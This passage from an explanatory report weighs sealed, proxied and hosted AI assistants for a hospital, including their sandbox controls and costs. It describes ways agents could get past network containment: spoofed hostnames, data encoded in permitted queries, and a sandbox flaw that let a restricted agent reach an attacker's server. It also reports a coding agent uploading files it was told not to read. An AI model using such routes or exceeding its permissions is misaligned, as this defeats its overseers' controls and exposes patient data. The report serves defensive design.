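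Protection ends when a result leaves the isolated area, as when a user accepts a suggested reply and the messaging app sends it. Chung and Badhe, who work at Google, make a similar point about AICore, the Android service that runs the small Gemini Nano model for other apps. AICore isolates each app's requests and is designed not to keep them, but the app that asked can store the answer or send it anywhere. The phone's owner must also trust the operating system's supplier, since an update could change all these rules.

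### Air-gapped cloud products

A hospital that doesn't want to assemble its own system can buy one. Google and Microsoft both sell versions of their cloud software that run in the customer's building without a connection to the vendor.

Google Distributed Cloud comes in two forms, air-gapped and connected. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes the air-gapped form as fully disconnected and running on hardware that Google supplies. In the connected form, Google manages the software on the customer's own hardware. Both can run Gemini, Google's proprietary model, so customers with an air gap don't always have to use an open-weight model. However, the latest Gemini Flash models were only in preview for connected customers in April 2026. Google's new gateway for these systems logs every model call, and those logs could replace part of the hospital's analytics service.

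Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes an import process much like the hospital's. Staff download the software on a connected machine, carry it in on a portable drive and verify it with a SHA-256 or MD5 hash. SHA-256 is the better choice because researchers have long been able to create two different files with the same MD5 hash. Staff also need to bring in a copy of the documentation, and Google's online support interface may not be available.

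Microsoft's equivalent is Azure Local, which runs Azure services on a customer's machines. The ordinary version must still contact Microsoft at least once every 30 days, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm. A separate option, disconnected operations, moves the management software from Microsoft's cloud into the customer's building. Microsoft warns that this requires extra hardware. The option left preview in early 2026, and customers must show a business need to buy it.

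Microsoft offers Foundry Local for running models on Azure Local. InfoQ's *Microsoft Makes Foundry Local and GitHub Enterprise Local Generally Available* (2026) reports that Foundry Local left preview at the company's November conference. The service for running agents and a way to switch a connected system to disconnected operation were still in preview. A hospital that wanted an assistant that uses tools but makes no outbound calls would therefore have to rely on preview software or supply its own agent.

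Foundry Local may have a more basic problem because it runs on Kubernetes, software that manages containers across several machines, according to Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?* (2026). An opinion article in Computer Weekly pointed out that Microsoft's list of known problems for the February release included the complete failure of its Kubernetes service in fully air-gapped systems. Microsoft may have fixed this since.

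Both companies' important promise is that the product works without a connection, but making a connection impossible depends on how the customer wires the building. Before signing, the hospital could ask the vendor to install the system with no outside cable, restart everything, run the assistant for more than 30 days and complete one update from a portable drive. A run that long would catch a hidden check-in or an expiring licence that a one-day demonstration would miss.

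## Designs with a few controlled outbound calls

A sealed assistant can't search the live web or use most of the strongest models. A hospital that wants either capability has to allow outbound traffic, usually by forcing all of it through one egress proxy. The protection depends on what the proxy can inspect in a request and whether every program has to go through it.

### How a proxy decides on a request

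Products force traffic through the proxy in different ways. On Linux, according to Anthropic, the sandbox for its coding agent Claude Code runs each command in a network namespace with no outside connection and gives the command the proxy's address. Programs that don't use that address, such as most database drivers, can't connect. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes a different method at Vercel, which rents out sandboxes for agents' code. A firewall on the host computer redirects DNS lookups and TCP connections, so programs don't need to support a proxy.

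The proxy should refuse a request unless a rule permits it. SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes this policy as SC-7(5), "deny by default, allow by exception", an enhancement to its boundary-protection control. It applies to outgoing as well as incoming traffic. If somebody forgets to permit a service, it stops working and people complain, whereas a service that somebody forgets to block under an allow-by-default policy can leak data with probably nobody noticing.

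Default refusal can have bugs. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a flaw, since patched, in the software that Claude Code's sandbox uses. If the list of permitted domains was empty, the software didn't properly enforce its network limits, so an empty list could allow more access than one with domains on it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an Amazon code sandbox still allowed DNS lookups when set to have no network access.

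When a rule might permit the request, the proxy can check several more things.

| Check | What the proxy sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The server's numerical address | Which of the services at that address will receive the request |
| Name | The host name that the program gives as it opens an encrypted connection | Whether the name is true, and everything sent afterwards |
| Calling program | Which program opened the connection | Who or what told the program to do so |
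| Method and path, after decryption | Whether the request fetches or submits, and from which part of the site | Data hidden in a permitted request |
| Content, after decryption | The full text | Data that the sender has encoded, reworded or split up |

Filtering outbound calls by IP address is imprecise because many sites can share one address. Databricks, a data-processing company, warns that its filter allows every domain that shares an IP address with a permitted domain.

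Names are more precise, but they come from the program the proxy is supposed to control. Anthropic warns that hostile code could give a permitted name and still reach a host outside the list, because by default its proxy doesn't decrypt the request to check that the host matches the name. A permitted name can also resolve to an unexpected address. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has refused names that resolve only to the user's own machine or to the internal address where cloud computers get their access keys. Earlier versions connected to whatever address the name resolved to.

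OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, also checks which program is calling. According to NVIDIA, it permits a connection only if the host, port and program all match the same rule. Such a rule would have hindered malware like SesameOp, unless the malware ran inside the permitted program.

The proxy has to decrypt a request to check its method and path. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell can then let an agent read from a service but not change anything there. In the sandbox that Microsoft's *Control egress* describes, the proxy applies the first rule that matches, so a broad permission placed above a narrow refusal overrides it. Decryption also exposes readable patient data to the proxy. Vercel limits this exposure by decrypting only traffic to the destinations that need it, with a certificate authority that it creates for one sandbox and then discards.

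Even a tight rule can let data out. Suppose the hospital permits only GET requests to one page of one search service, with queries of up to 100 characters. If each character can be any of 64 symbols, it carries 6 bits, so one query could hold 600 bits, enough for four 128-bit keys. A content filter could refuse queries that look random, but ordinary words can also encode data, with fewer bits per character.

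### Keys, logs and timing

An agent often needs a key to use a service, and any program in the sandbox can copy a key that is stored there. A proxy can prevent this by adding the key after the request leaves the sandbox. Claude Code gives commands a placeholder, and its proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to permitted hosts. To do this, the proxy must decrypt the requests, a feature Anthropic still labels experimental. Malware like the LiteLLM packages would have found only placeholders for keys protected this way.

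The agent can still do whatever the key permits while it runs. Tuttle therefore recommends limiting the key to particular operations, such as submitting a result but not reading other data from the same service. The proxy also has to send the key to the right server. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports a flaw that could send a developer's key to an attacker's server without leaving a trace in the security logs. Docker fixed the flaw on 30 November.

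OpenShell logs the host, port, program and reason for every connection it blocks. This log misses leaks through permitted services, so it is not the complete record of exfiltration attempts that NVIDIA claims. The hospital should also log permitted requests and their sizes.

A case from July 2026 shows why the size of outbound calls matters. *AI Agent Governance*, by Roy and Narang, describes how a researcher intercepted the traffic of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, while it worked on a 12 GB code repository. A background upload had sent about 5.1 GiB to Google's cloud storage and was still running when the recording stopped. In a follow-up test, the uploaded archive included files that the agent had been told not to read. Turning off the option to "improve the model" made no difference at the time. A server-side change ended the whole-repository uploads on 13 July. An allowlist without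 Google's storage service would have blocked the upload. With a looser list, an upload of several gigabytes during a small coding task would at least have stood out in the log.

Outbound rules can also change during a task. Tuttle suggests allowing access to the package registry while trusted software installs, then blocking it before the agent runs any code it has written. Similarly, the hospital could block the search route just before its assistant opens a patient's record.

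### Current products and their defaults

| Product | Network access before anyone changes a setting | What stays open under its restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel Sandbox | The whole public internet | The permitted destinations, or nothing if the user selects full denial |
| Microsoft Foundry | Unrestricted at account level | Foundry's own platform connections |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Model calls through one internal address | Those model calls, which may go to a cloud provider |
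| Claude Code's sandbox | Unrestricted, because the sandbox is off | Model calls, web fetching and plugins |
| Codex on a user's computer | None for the commands it runs | Model calls to OpenAI |
| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | Normal ChatGPT access, because the mode is off | Prompts to OpenAI, stored web pages and any apps that administrators permit |

Most of these products leave the network open by default, the opposite of what SC-7(5) recommends. Vercel says its default lets users install packages and download data freely. Its strictest setting, full denial, also blocks DNS.

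Foundry is Microsoft's platform for building and hosting agents. Turbot, which makes cloud-management software, lists unrestricted access as the account default in *Azure > AI Foundry > Account > Outbound Network Access*. In September 2026, Microsoft added outbound policies for individual hosted agents. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that may contact only a finance service and a vendor service. The feature is in preview, and Microsoft doesn't intend it for production use.

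Foundry's policies have an Audit mode for observing the agent's calls and an Enforced mode that applies the limits. The sample policy could easily mislead a reviewer because it contains the words "Blocking" and "Deny" while its network mode is Audit. Imam recommends testing both a permitted call and a forbidden one under Enforced, which would expose the mistake. A denial doesn't apply to the connections that Foundry itself needs. The hospital could put a boundary around all of its agents by using the managed virtual network that Microsoft offers separately.

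By default, an OpenShell agent can reach only `inference.local`, an internal address for model calls. According to NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing*, a router removes any credentials the agent supplied, adds its own and forwards the request to the model an administrator has chosen. Despite the internal address, this model may run in the cloud, since the supported providers include Anthropic and NVIDIA. NVIDIA's description of "zero cloud egress" is therefore true only if the administrator has selected a local model server and left outside model providers off the allowlist.

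One setting determines the model for every sandbox on an OpenShell gateway, and changes take effect within about five seconds, without a restart. An administrator could mistakenly redirect every agent's prompts to a cloud provider without interrupting the agents. Products built on OpenShell can also add their own exceptions. For example, NemoClaw, an NVIDIA product, permits calls to one of NVIDIA's cloud model addresses by default.

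Of the two coding agents, Codex starts with network access off, and OpenAI labels the setting that turns it on "Elevated Risk". But Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone enables it. Once enabled, the sandbox starts with no permitted domains, and in the ordinary modes a command that needs a new domain has to wait for approval.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Plugins and the tool that fetches web pages run outside it, so the sandbox's list of permitted domains doesn't limit them. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. The agent may also ask to repeat a failed command outside the sandbox. An organisation can prevent both by setting `failIfUnavailable` to true and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. To cover plugins as well, it has to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine. Anthropic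 says the sandbox is not a complete isolation boundary.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting for people at high risk of attack, such as executives. It is meant to stop a prompt injection from sending data out. ChatGPT can browse only pages that OpenAI has already stored, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off Deep Research and Agent Mode and stops ChatGPT from downloading files. Lockdown Mode would probably have blocked ShadowLeak, which used Deep Research to send out email data.

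The boundary here is OpenAI's network, so the hospital's prompts and uploaded files still go to OpenAI. Stored pages and uploads can still contain injected instructions, which could make an answer wrong. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the mode doesn't automatically disable connected apps in organisation-managed workspaces. Administrators decide which apps to allow, and OpenAI advises against letting an app write data if an attacker might be able to see the result. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex.

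Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the design. It has an advantage over telling the model what not to do, because a disabled feature stays disabled even if the model follows an attacker's instructions. However, users with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode will stop all data from getting out.

### The Vercel Sandbox flaw

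In October 2026, the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that an agent restricted to permitted servers could still get data to an attacker's server. The sandbox never contacted that server directly, so the traffic looked normal from the sandbox's side. AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack but couldn't rule it out.

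AIR co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel had told AIR that it needed time to find a fix and didn't yet know how to make one. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment.

Vercel had taken this kind of risk seriously. In August, Tuttle had warned that hostile code needs only one network path that the security design overlooked. Vercel also offered $1 million in a challenge to break its sandbox. Exploiting the flaw requires a permitted server, so a sandbox that denies all outbound access should be safe from it. A customer who needs some access can reduce the risk by permitting fewer servers and keeping valuable data out of the sandbox.

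### Confidential computing for hosted models

A proxy can limit where a prompt goes, but Roy and Narang point out that it can't prove how the provider handles the data afterwards. Confidential computing is meant to solve this. The prompt still leaves the hospital, but it goes to a machine whose operator shouldn't be able to read it.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is the best-known example. It handles requests that are too demanding for the model on a user's phone or computer. In outline, it works like this:

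1. When a server starts, its hardware calculates a hash of the software it is about to run. It then signs a statement that links this hash to an encryption key. The statement is called an *attestation*.
2. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the hash in a public log of approved software. Apple can add entries to this log but can't secretly change or remove them.
3. If both checks succeed, the device encrypts the request with the key from the statement. Other machines that pass it along can't read it.
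4. The server decrypts the request in protected memory, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer. Apple designed the software to keep no user data afterwards and to give staff no remote way in.

A relay run by another company hides the device's network address from Apple, which makes it harder to direct one person's requests to a compromised server.

The public log prevents Apple from secretly running a special version for one customer, because devices refuse software that isn't in the log. The log doesn't show that the software is harmless, so outside researchers have to examine the software images, which Apple publishes for that purpose.

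Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, both announced in 2025, use a similar design. Like Apple's system, they mainly serve the companies' own products. A hospital would more likely rent a confidential virtual machine and graphics processor from a cloud provider, or use a model service built on them. It would then need its own software to check the attestation before sending any records.

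That check is easy to get wrong. The security company Cure53 (2026) audited an AI service from ExpressVPN that runs in protected hardware. It found that the service didn't verify attestations or the processor's signing key, and rated the problem high severity. Without this check, data could be encrypted correctly but sent to an unprotected machine. Another serious flaw could have let an attacker alter the protected environment's configuration. ExpressVPN may have fixed both flaws since the audit.

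Customers also have to trust the chip maker and the people with physical access to the servers. In the TEE.fail attack of 2025, researchers with physical access to Intel servers extracted attestation keys using equipment costing less than $1,000. An attacker could use such a key to make an ordinary machine look like a protected one. Customers therefore have good reason to ask who can enter the data centre, although the attack is much harder to carry out than reading a log file.

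Confidential computing serves only the first of the three aims of restricting outbound calls, keeping data in. It lets the customer check part of what the provider would otherwise only promise. The timing and size of the encrypted messages still reveal some information.

Protected memory does not keep hostile input out, since an injected instruction reaches the model as it would anywhere else. It also does not limit a misbehaving agent, because the agent's commands run on the hospital's side. It can make misuse harder to detect, because the provider can't review the prompts. Automated checks could run inside the protected machine, but the customer would have to trust what they report to the provider.

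### Sending only harmless work out

A hybrid system uses a local model for sensitive questions and a hosted one for the rest. In a hospital, for example, an on-site router reads each prompt and selects the model. It can send "What interacts with apixaban?" to the hosted model, but it sends a question about a particular patient's kidney results to the local one.

If the router keeps a harmless question inside, the doctor may get a weaker answer, but if it sends a sensitive one out, patient data leaves the hospital and can't be taken back. If 4,000 of the hospital's 5,000 daily questions contain patient details and the router wrongly keeps 5% of the harmless ones inside, 50 questions a day may get weaker answers.

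| Share of sensitive questions the router misses | Sensitive questions sent out per day | Per year | Share of all outgoing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 73,000 | 17% |
| 1% | 40 | 14,600 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 1,460 | 0.4% |

A router that correctly classifies 99% of sensitive questions would still leak more than 14,000 of them a year. The hospital could make the router more cautious, but then more harmless questions would stay inside and the hosted model would be less useful.

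The router also has to check the whole prompt. The application usually sends the earlier conversation, including the patient's results, even with a harmless-looking follow-up such as "and if that gets worse?" Some details identify a person only in combination, such as a rare disease, an age and a small town. If the router is itself a language model, text in a scanned letter could cause it to classify the prompt as safe. Removing names and numbers before sending a prompt has the same weakness, since every detail the software misses is still sent.

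Choosing between the local and hosted models based on where the data came from is safer than choosing based on how the prompt is worded. Once a conversation has opened a patient's record, everything in that conversation stays on the local model, which is a simple form of information-flow tracking. For general questions, the doctor opens a separate conversation that has no access to records. Patient details can then reach the hosted model only if somebody types or pastes them in, and a classifier can check for that as a second safeguard.

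On OpenShell, where all sandboxes on a gateway share one model, the hospital would need two gateways for this. One would have a local model and access to records, and the other would have a hosted model and no access to records. The administrator would have to ensure that no shared folder or plugin connects the two.

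## Cost studies: hardware, model quality and upkeep

A hospital that runs its own model pays for the hardware even when nobody is using it, whereas with a hosted model it pays only for the tokens it uses. Published comparisons disagree about which option costs less, largely because they assume different workloads for the hardware and use different hosted models for comparison.

### The break-even calculation

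Suppose the local system has a fixed monthly cost *F* and uses electricity worth *e* per token, while the hosted model costs *p* per token. At a monthly volume *V*, the local bill is *F* + *eV* and the hosted bill is *pV*. They are equal at

*V*\* = *F* / (*p* − *e*).

Above this volume the local system is cheaper, as long as the hardware can process that many tokens. If *e* is higher than *p*, the local system is not cheaper at any volume.

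If the hospital buys its hardware, it has to convert the price into a monthly cost. *Amortisation* does this by spreading the price over the hardware's working life, so a $60,000 server that lasts 36 months costs $1,667 a month. Some studies instead calculate the payback time, which is the purchase price divided by the monthly saving.

*Utilisation* is the share of a machine's maximum output that it produces. A server that rents for $7 an hour and can generate 6,000 tokens a second costs $0.32 per million tokens at full utilisation and $6.48 per million at 5%.

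*Prompt caching* can lower the hosted price. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic normally charges $5 per million input tokens, but $6.25 to store them and $0.50 to reuse them. Agents benefit a lot because they resend the whole conversation at every step. The hospital's assistant also resends text when it repeats its first prompt with the search results added.

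### Two months at Pegatron

The most detailed comparison comes from Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) followed one developer working on the same production software for two 28-day periods. The developer used Claude Code with the hosted models Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in the first period, which began on 11 May, and Opencode, an open-source agent, with the open-weight models GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 on Pegatron's own cluster in the second, which began on 8 June. The local models were compressed to about 4 bits per parameter, which let GLM-5.2 fit on four NVIDIA B200 processors.

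| | Hosted Opus | Local GLM |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 15.3 billion | 0.9 billion |
| Computing cost | $8,785 | $10,752 dedicated, or $2,560 shared |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.57 | $11.87 dedicated, or $2.83 shared |
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 246 | 367 |
| Share of commits that were repairs | 45.9% | 74.9% |
| Longest unbroken run of repairs | 18 | 58 |

The two local prices differ only in who pays for idle time. Both use a rental rate of $16 an hour for the four processors. The dedicated price covers all 672 hours of the period, while the shared price covers 160 hours, a standard working month. The agents also ran unattended outside working hours, so the 160 hours are a billing rule and don't measure actual use.

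Anthropic served 99.3% of the input from its cache. Without caching, the bill would have been far higher, at $77,059. The hosted model was cheaper per token but cost more than the shared hardware, because it processed 17 times as many tokens to produce a similar amount of code. Price per token is therefore a poor guide to total cost when two agents use very different numbers of tokens.

The comparison with Claude also mixes the choice of model with the choice of where to run it. GLM-5.2 was available as a hosted model for $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the local period's tokens would have cost about $1,280 even without a caching discount, which is half the shared hardware price and about an eighth of the dedicated one. The saving over Claude came from a cheaper model and fewer tokens. Running the model in-house increased the cost but kept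 the code on Pegatron's network.

Peng and colleagues counted a commit as a repair if its message contained a word such as "fix" or "bug". Among changes of similar size, the odds that a commit was a repair were about 3.6 times higher with GLM. They then added labour, at 15 minutes per repair and $35 an hour, and the local system's running costs. The totals were $9,774 for the hosted model, $5,859 for shared hardware and $14,051 for dedicated hardware.

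The labour assumptions favour the local system because the 162 extra repairs cost only $1,418. Shared hardware's advantage would disappear if each repair took about $33 of a developer's time, which is 56 minutes at Pegatron's wage or 20 minutes at $100 an hour.

The study's design has serious confounds. The developer was Peng, who knew what the study was testing, and the repair count was based on Peng's own commit messages. The hosted period always came first. The model, the agent software and the compression all changed together, so the study can't show which of them caused the extra repairs. Anthropic also designs Claude Code for its own models, while Opencode has to work with many.

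One confound, however, narrows the gap between the two periods. Repairs to the testing system made up 47 of the 113 repairs in the hosted period, but 30 of 275 in the local period. Excluding them widens the gap, giving repair shares of 33% for the hosted period and 73% for the local period. The local set-up probably did need more repairs, but one developer's results can't show how large the difference would be elsewhere.

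### Why the studies disagree

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) calculated payback times of 0.3 to 69 months for nine open-weight models. A $2,000 consumer graphics card running a 32-billion-parameter model paid for itself in 2.3 months compared with paying for GPT-5. A $240,000 set of 16 data-centre processors took 69 months. The paper counted only the processors and their electricity, and left staff and maintenance for later work.

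The calculation assumes that the hardware runs at full speed throughout office hours. For the $2,000 card, that means about 127 million tokens a month. Pan and colleagues nevertheless recommend such cards to small companies that use fewer than 10 million. At 10 million tokens, GPT-5 would cost about $71 a month, so the card would take more than two years to pay for itself. Their formula also assumes two output tokens for every input token, but an assistant that reads long documents and writes short answers uses more input than output. Because GPT-5's output costs eight times as much as its input, the formula overstates what the hosted model would cost for such an assistant.

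In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured how the cost of running a model changes with load, sending between 1 and 200 requests a second to three open-weight models on rented H100 processors. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, cost $7.60 per million output tokens at one request a second and $0.31 at full load. Across all configurations, the cost ranged from $0.21 to $15.25. The highest figure was for the larger Mixtral model, and it exceeded the $15 price of the same amount of output from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

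The lowest prices also come with long waits. When Llama was cheapest to run, the slowest 1% of requests waited more than seven seconds for the first word. Patil's cheapest setting that kept this wait below 0.3 seconds cost $0.37. Adding processors can also raise the cost per token. Moving Mixtral from two A100s, an older type of processor, to four increased its output by a third but its cost per token by half.

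The hospital would be at the expensive end of Patil's curve. With two model calls per question, its 5,000 daily questions produce 10,000 calls, or one every nine seconds on average. Even if they all came within ten working hours, the rate would be well below one a second. Caching wouldn't help much. In Patil's tests it cut local costs by 20% to 22% under heavy load but made almost no difference under light load, because the processor costs the same whether it is busy or not.

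The lowest local prices come from studies that count only electricity. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) puts the cost of running small models on consumer cards at $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens for most work. It estimates that the hardware adds another $0.01 to $0.05 over two years. At 30 million tokens a day, a $2,000 RTX 5090 card paid for itself in 292 days compared with GPT-5 nano, a cheap hosted model, and in four days compared with Claude Opus 4.5, though the models in the second comparison differ greatly in quality. At one million tokens a day, the payback time against GPT-5 nano was 24 years.

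The financial case for self-hosting is stronger for very large users. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that a busy conversational assistant would cost about $6 million a year through a proprietary model's API and $200,000 on the company's own hardware. The estimate leaves out engineers and model development, and the paper's firm claim is only that serving costs fall more than tenfold. The assistant handles around ten million conversation turns a year, each with up to three model calls of about 8,200 tokens. That could be 20 billion tokens a month, 17 times the hospital's volume.

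Most of these comparisons also use list prices, which large customers may not pay. Peng and colleagues calculate that a discount of about 45% would have reduced the Claude bill to the cost of shared hardware at Pegatron.

### The hospital's bill

The hospital uses 1.2 billion tokens a month. In *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026) price a rented machine with one A100 at $3.07 an hour, or $2,241 a month. They estimate that it can process 288 million tokens a month at 70% utilisation. The hospital would need five of these machines, which would cost about $11,200 a month in total, compared with $720 a month for a hosted model at $0.60 per million tokens.

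That estimate assumes a 2024 model with seven or eight billion parameters, and its capacity figure looks far too low. In the paper's measurements, one A100 gave each of 200 simultaneous users 21 to 27 tokens a second, which at 70% utilisation comes to 7.6 to 9.8 billion tokens a month. Patil's result for the same type of processor implies about 5 billion. One machine should therefore be enough for the hospital, although at $2,241 it would still cost three times the hosted price.

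Buying a consumer card could reverse the result for a small model. In Knoop and Holtmann's test with 8,000-token prompts, an RTX 5090 handled about 0.8 requests a second, nearly three times the hospital's average during a ten-hour working day. Spread over three years, the card costs $56 a month, and running it constantly adds about $31 for electricity. The $87 total excludes the rest of the computer and the staff. That is far below $720, but GPT-5 nano would cost only about $102 if 90% of the tokens were input, so the saving depends on which hosted model the hospital would otherwise use.

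For questions about drug doses, the hospital would probably want a much stronger model. Running GLM-5.2 on four B200 processors all month costs $11,680 at Pegatron's rental rate. At Pegatron, they handled 0.9 billion tokens in 28 days, so they can probably handle the hospital's monthly token total, but the hospital should test whether they can keep up during its busiest hour.

For hosted models, *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), which tests AI agents on a synthetic biobank, reports token counts and bills that imply prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5. Input made up 90% to 97% of the hosted models' tokens in those tests. The table assumes no caching and, unless otherwise noted, 90% input tokens.

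| Monthly comparison for 1.2 billion tokens | Local | Hosted | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 against Opus 5 | $11,680 | $8,400 | Hosted |
| The same, with one-third output | $11,680 | $14,000 | Local |
| One-third output, plus one engineer at $3,125 | $14,805 | $14,000 | Hosted |
| GLM-5.2 on hardware shared equally with another hospital, against Opus 5 | $5,840 | $8,400 | Local |
| GLM-5.2 on both sides | $11,680 | $2,040 | Hosted |

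The mix of input and output alone can change which option costs less. Excluding the engineer's cost, the two bills are equal when output makes up 24% of the tokens. An assistant that reads long records and gives short answers would stay below that share, while one that drafts many letters might not. If half the input repeated an earlier prompt, caching would reduce the bill for the hosted model, Opus, from $8,400 to about $6,650.

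If 90% of tokens are input and none are cached, the local system breaks even with Opus at about 1.7 billion tokens a month, or 2.1 billion including the cost of the engineer. Duke's Scout assistant uses nearly 40 billion a month, so a system with similar usage could justify its own hardware, but it would need more than four processors.

The last row shows most clearly what it costs to keep the data in-house, because the hospital gets the same model either way. The difference is $9,640 a month, or about $19 per staff member.

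However, the local figure is a rental price. Rented cloud processors are outside the hospital's own network, so a hospital that must keep the assistant inside that network would have to buy the hardware. It would also need a second set, or accept that the assistant stops working when the first fails.

### The quality gap

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. In October, it estimated that the gap in cyber capability was six to seven months. Because the second estimate covers only cyber capability, the two don't show that the overall gap has grown.

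A model's performance on the hospital's own kind of work matters more than its overall lag. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested models on a wide range of tasks, including processing legal documents.

| Model | Average across all tests | Legal document processing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, hosted | 79.5 | 78.9 |
| GLM-5.2, large open-weight | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, smaller open-weight | 71.7 | 74.7 |
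| Gemma 4 31B, smaller open-weight | 71.2 | 76.6 |

On these document tasks, Gemma did as well as the much larger GLM-5.2 and came within about two points of Opus. A hospital might therefore manage with much cheaper hardware if its assistant mainly finds and summarises information. But a legal test doesn't measure how well a model interprets kidney results, and the smaller models did worse across the full range of tasks.

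Compression can also lower quality. Knoop and Holtmann found that a 4-bit format lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by about two percentage points on each of three tests, and Gemma 3 12B's by up to four. The hospital should test the compressed version it plans to run, since published scores may come from the uncompressed version.

A small difference on a benchmark can become a large one in long tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 62.1% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8. At Pegatron, the difference in repair commits was 29 percentage points. Errors that build up over many steps may explain some of that gap. If one model gets each step right 97% of the time and another 95%, their chances of completing 20 steps without an error are 54% and 36%. Over two steps, the chances are 94% and 90%. The hospital's assistant usually makes only two model calls per question, so accumulated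 errors should affect it less than they affect a coding agent.

Even a few extra errors could cost more than the hardware. Suppose one question in 50 takes staff five minutes longer because the local model is weaker. At 5,000 questions a day, that adds 250 hours a month. At Pegatron's $35 an hour, the lost time would cost $8,750, more than the whole Opus bill, and doctors' time generally costs more than $35 an hour. The hospital should measure how long staff spend correcting each model's answers before it compares hardware prices.

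### Upkeep

Peng and colleagues add $893 per 28-day period for running the local system, made up of $813 for power and cooling, $50 for space and bandwidth, and about $30 for staff. The staff figure is low because the calculation divides one engineer's monthly pay of $3,125 among roughly 100 developers. A hospital with one assistant has few other projects to split the engineer's pay across.

One engineer also can't cover all 168 hours of the week, which would take more than four people working 40 hours each. The hospital would more likely train its existing on-call staff to do the job, or leave the assistant down overnight when something breaks.

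Security fixes arrive late on a closed network. With monthly imports and a 14-day quarantine, a fix could take more than six weeks to arrive unless staff use the urgent path. If each import takes two people two days, the imports also use 32 hours of staff time a month. An attacker has to get inside the network before exploiting an old flaw on a sealed server, but malware could get in on a removable drive.

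The model also goes out of date. A local index can supply a new guideline, but the model may not recognise a drug approved after its training, or may give an outdated dose if the search finds nothing. Hosted models also have a training cut-off, but their providers pay for replacing them. The hospital could switch to a newer open-weight model once or twice a year and repeat its tests each time.

Further training is another way to update a model, but it costs more than most hospitals can afford. Thomson Reuters, a legal and news publisher, built its Thomson model by further training an open-weight Qwen model. Chen and colleagues put the cost of the final training run at under $450,000 and that of the whole development programme at about $40 million.

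A closed system also loses the provider's monitoring. A provider can notice an attack on one customer and use what it learns to protect the others, while the hospital sees only its own traffic. The local model may also have weaker defences. In the safety tests that Chen and colleagues label "robustness", GLM-5.2 scored 50.4 and Opus 4.8 scored 78.2. The hospital can add its own screening tools, but somebody has to update them and respond to their alerts.

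### Is a hosted service better defended?

Because of these upkeep problems, patient data could be safer in a large provider's data centre than on a neglected hospital server, which is a serious objection to running a model locally. A large provider has security specialists, constant monitoring and the money to replace weak systems, while a small hospital team may have none of these.

The objection is weaker in the running example because the patient records stay in the hospital even when it uses a hosted model. The same small team still has to defend the record database and the application server there, and the hosted model adds another place where excerpts from the records could leak.

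The right comparison is between the provider's risk and the extra risk from a local model server, not the hospital's overall risk. Suppose the hospital's existing systems have a 5% chance of a serious breach each year, and the provider has a 0.5% chance of leaking the hospital's prompts. Although the provider is ten times better defended, using it raises the total risk to about 5.5%. Running the model locally is safer if the new server adds less than half a percentage point.

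A sealed model server could add very little risk, because an intruder who reached it would already be inside the hospital's network and could probably attack the record database directly. But a server with a forgotten remote-access account gives an intruder a new way in. The objection is therefore much stronger against a local model on a connected server than against one with no route to the outside.

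The size of a possible breach matters as well as its likelihood. The provider receives only excerpts, and with zero data retention it may have few of them stored at the time of a breach. A badly designed local server could expose the whole record database. But a provider holds data from many customers, which makes it a more valuable target.

For hospitals that already keep their records with a cloud company, a hosted model inside the same cloud account may add little new exposure, and a separate local server could add more. The objection is also stronger if nobody has time to maintain the isolation. OpenAI's specialists rebuilt a package server without installing an available security update, and a small team could easily make the same mistake. A hospital that can't assign someone to import updates, repeat the network tests and answer alarms is probably safer with a hosted model and a strict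 contract.
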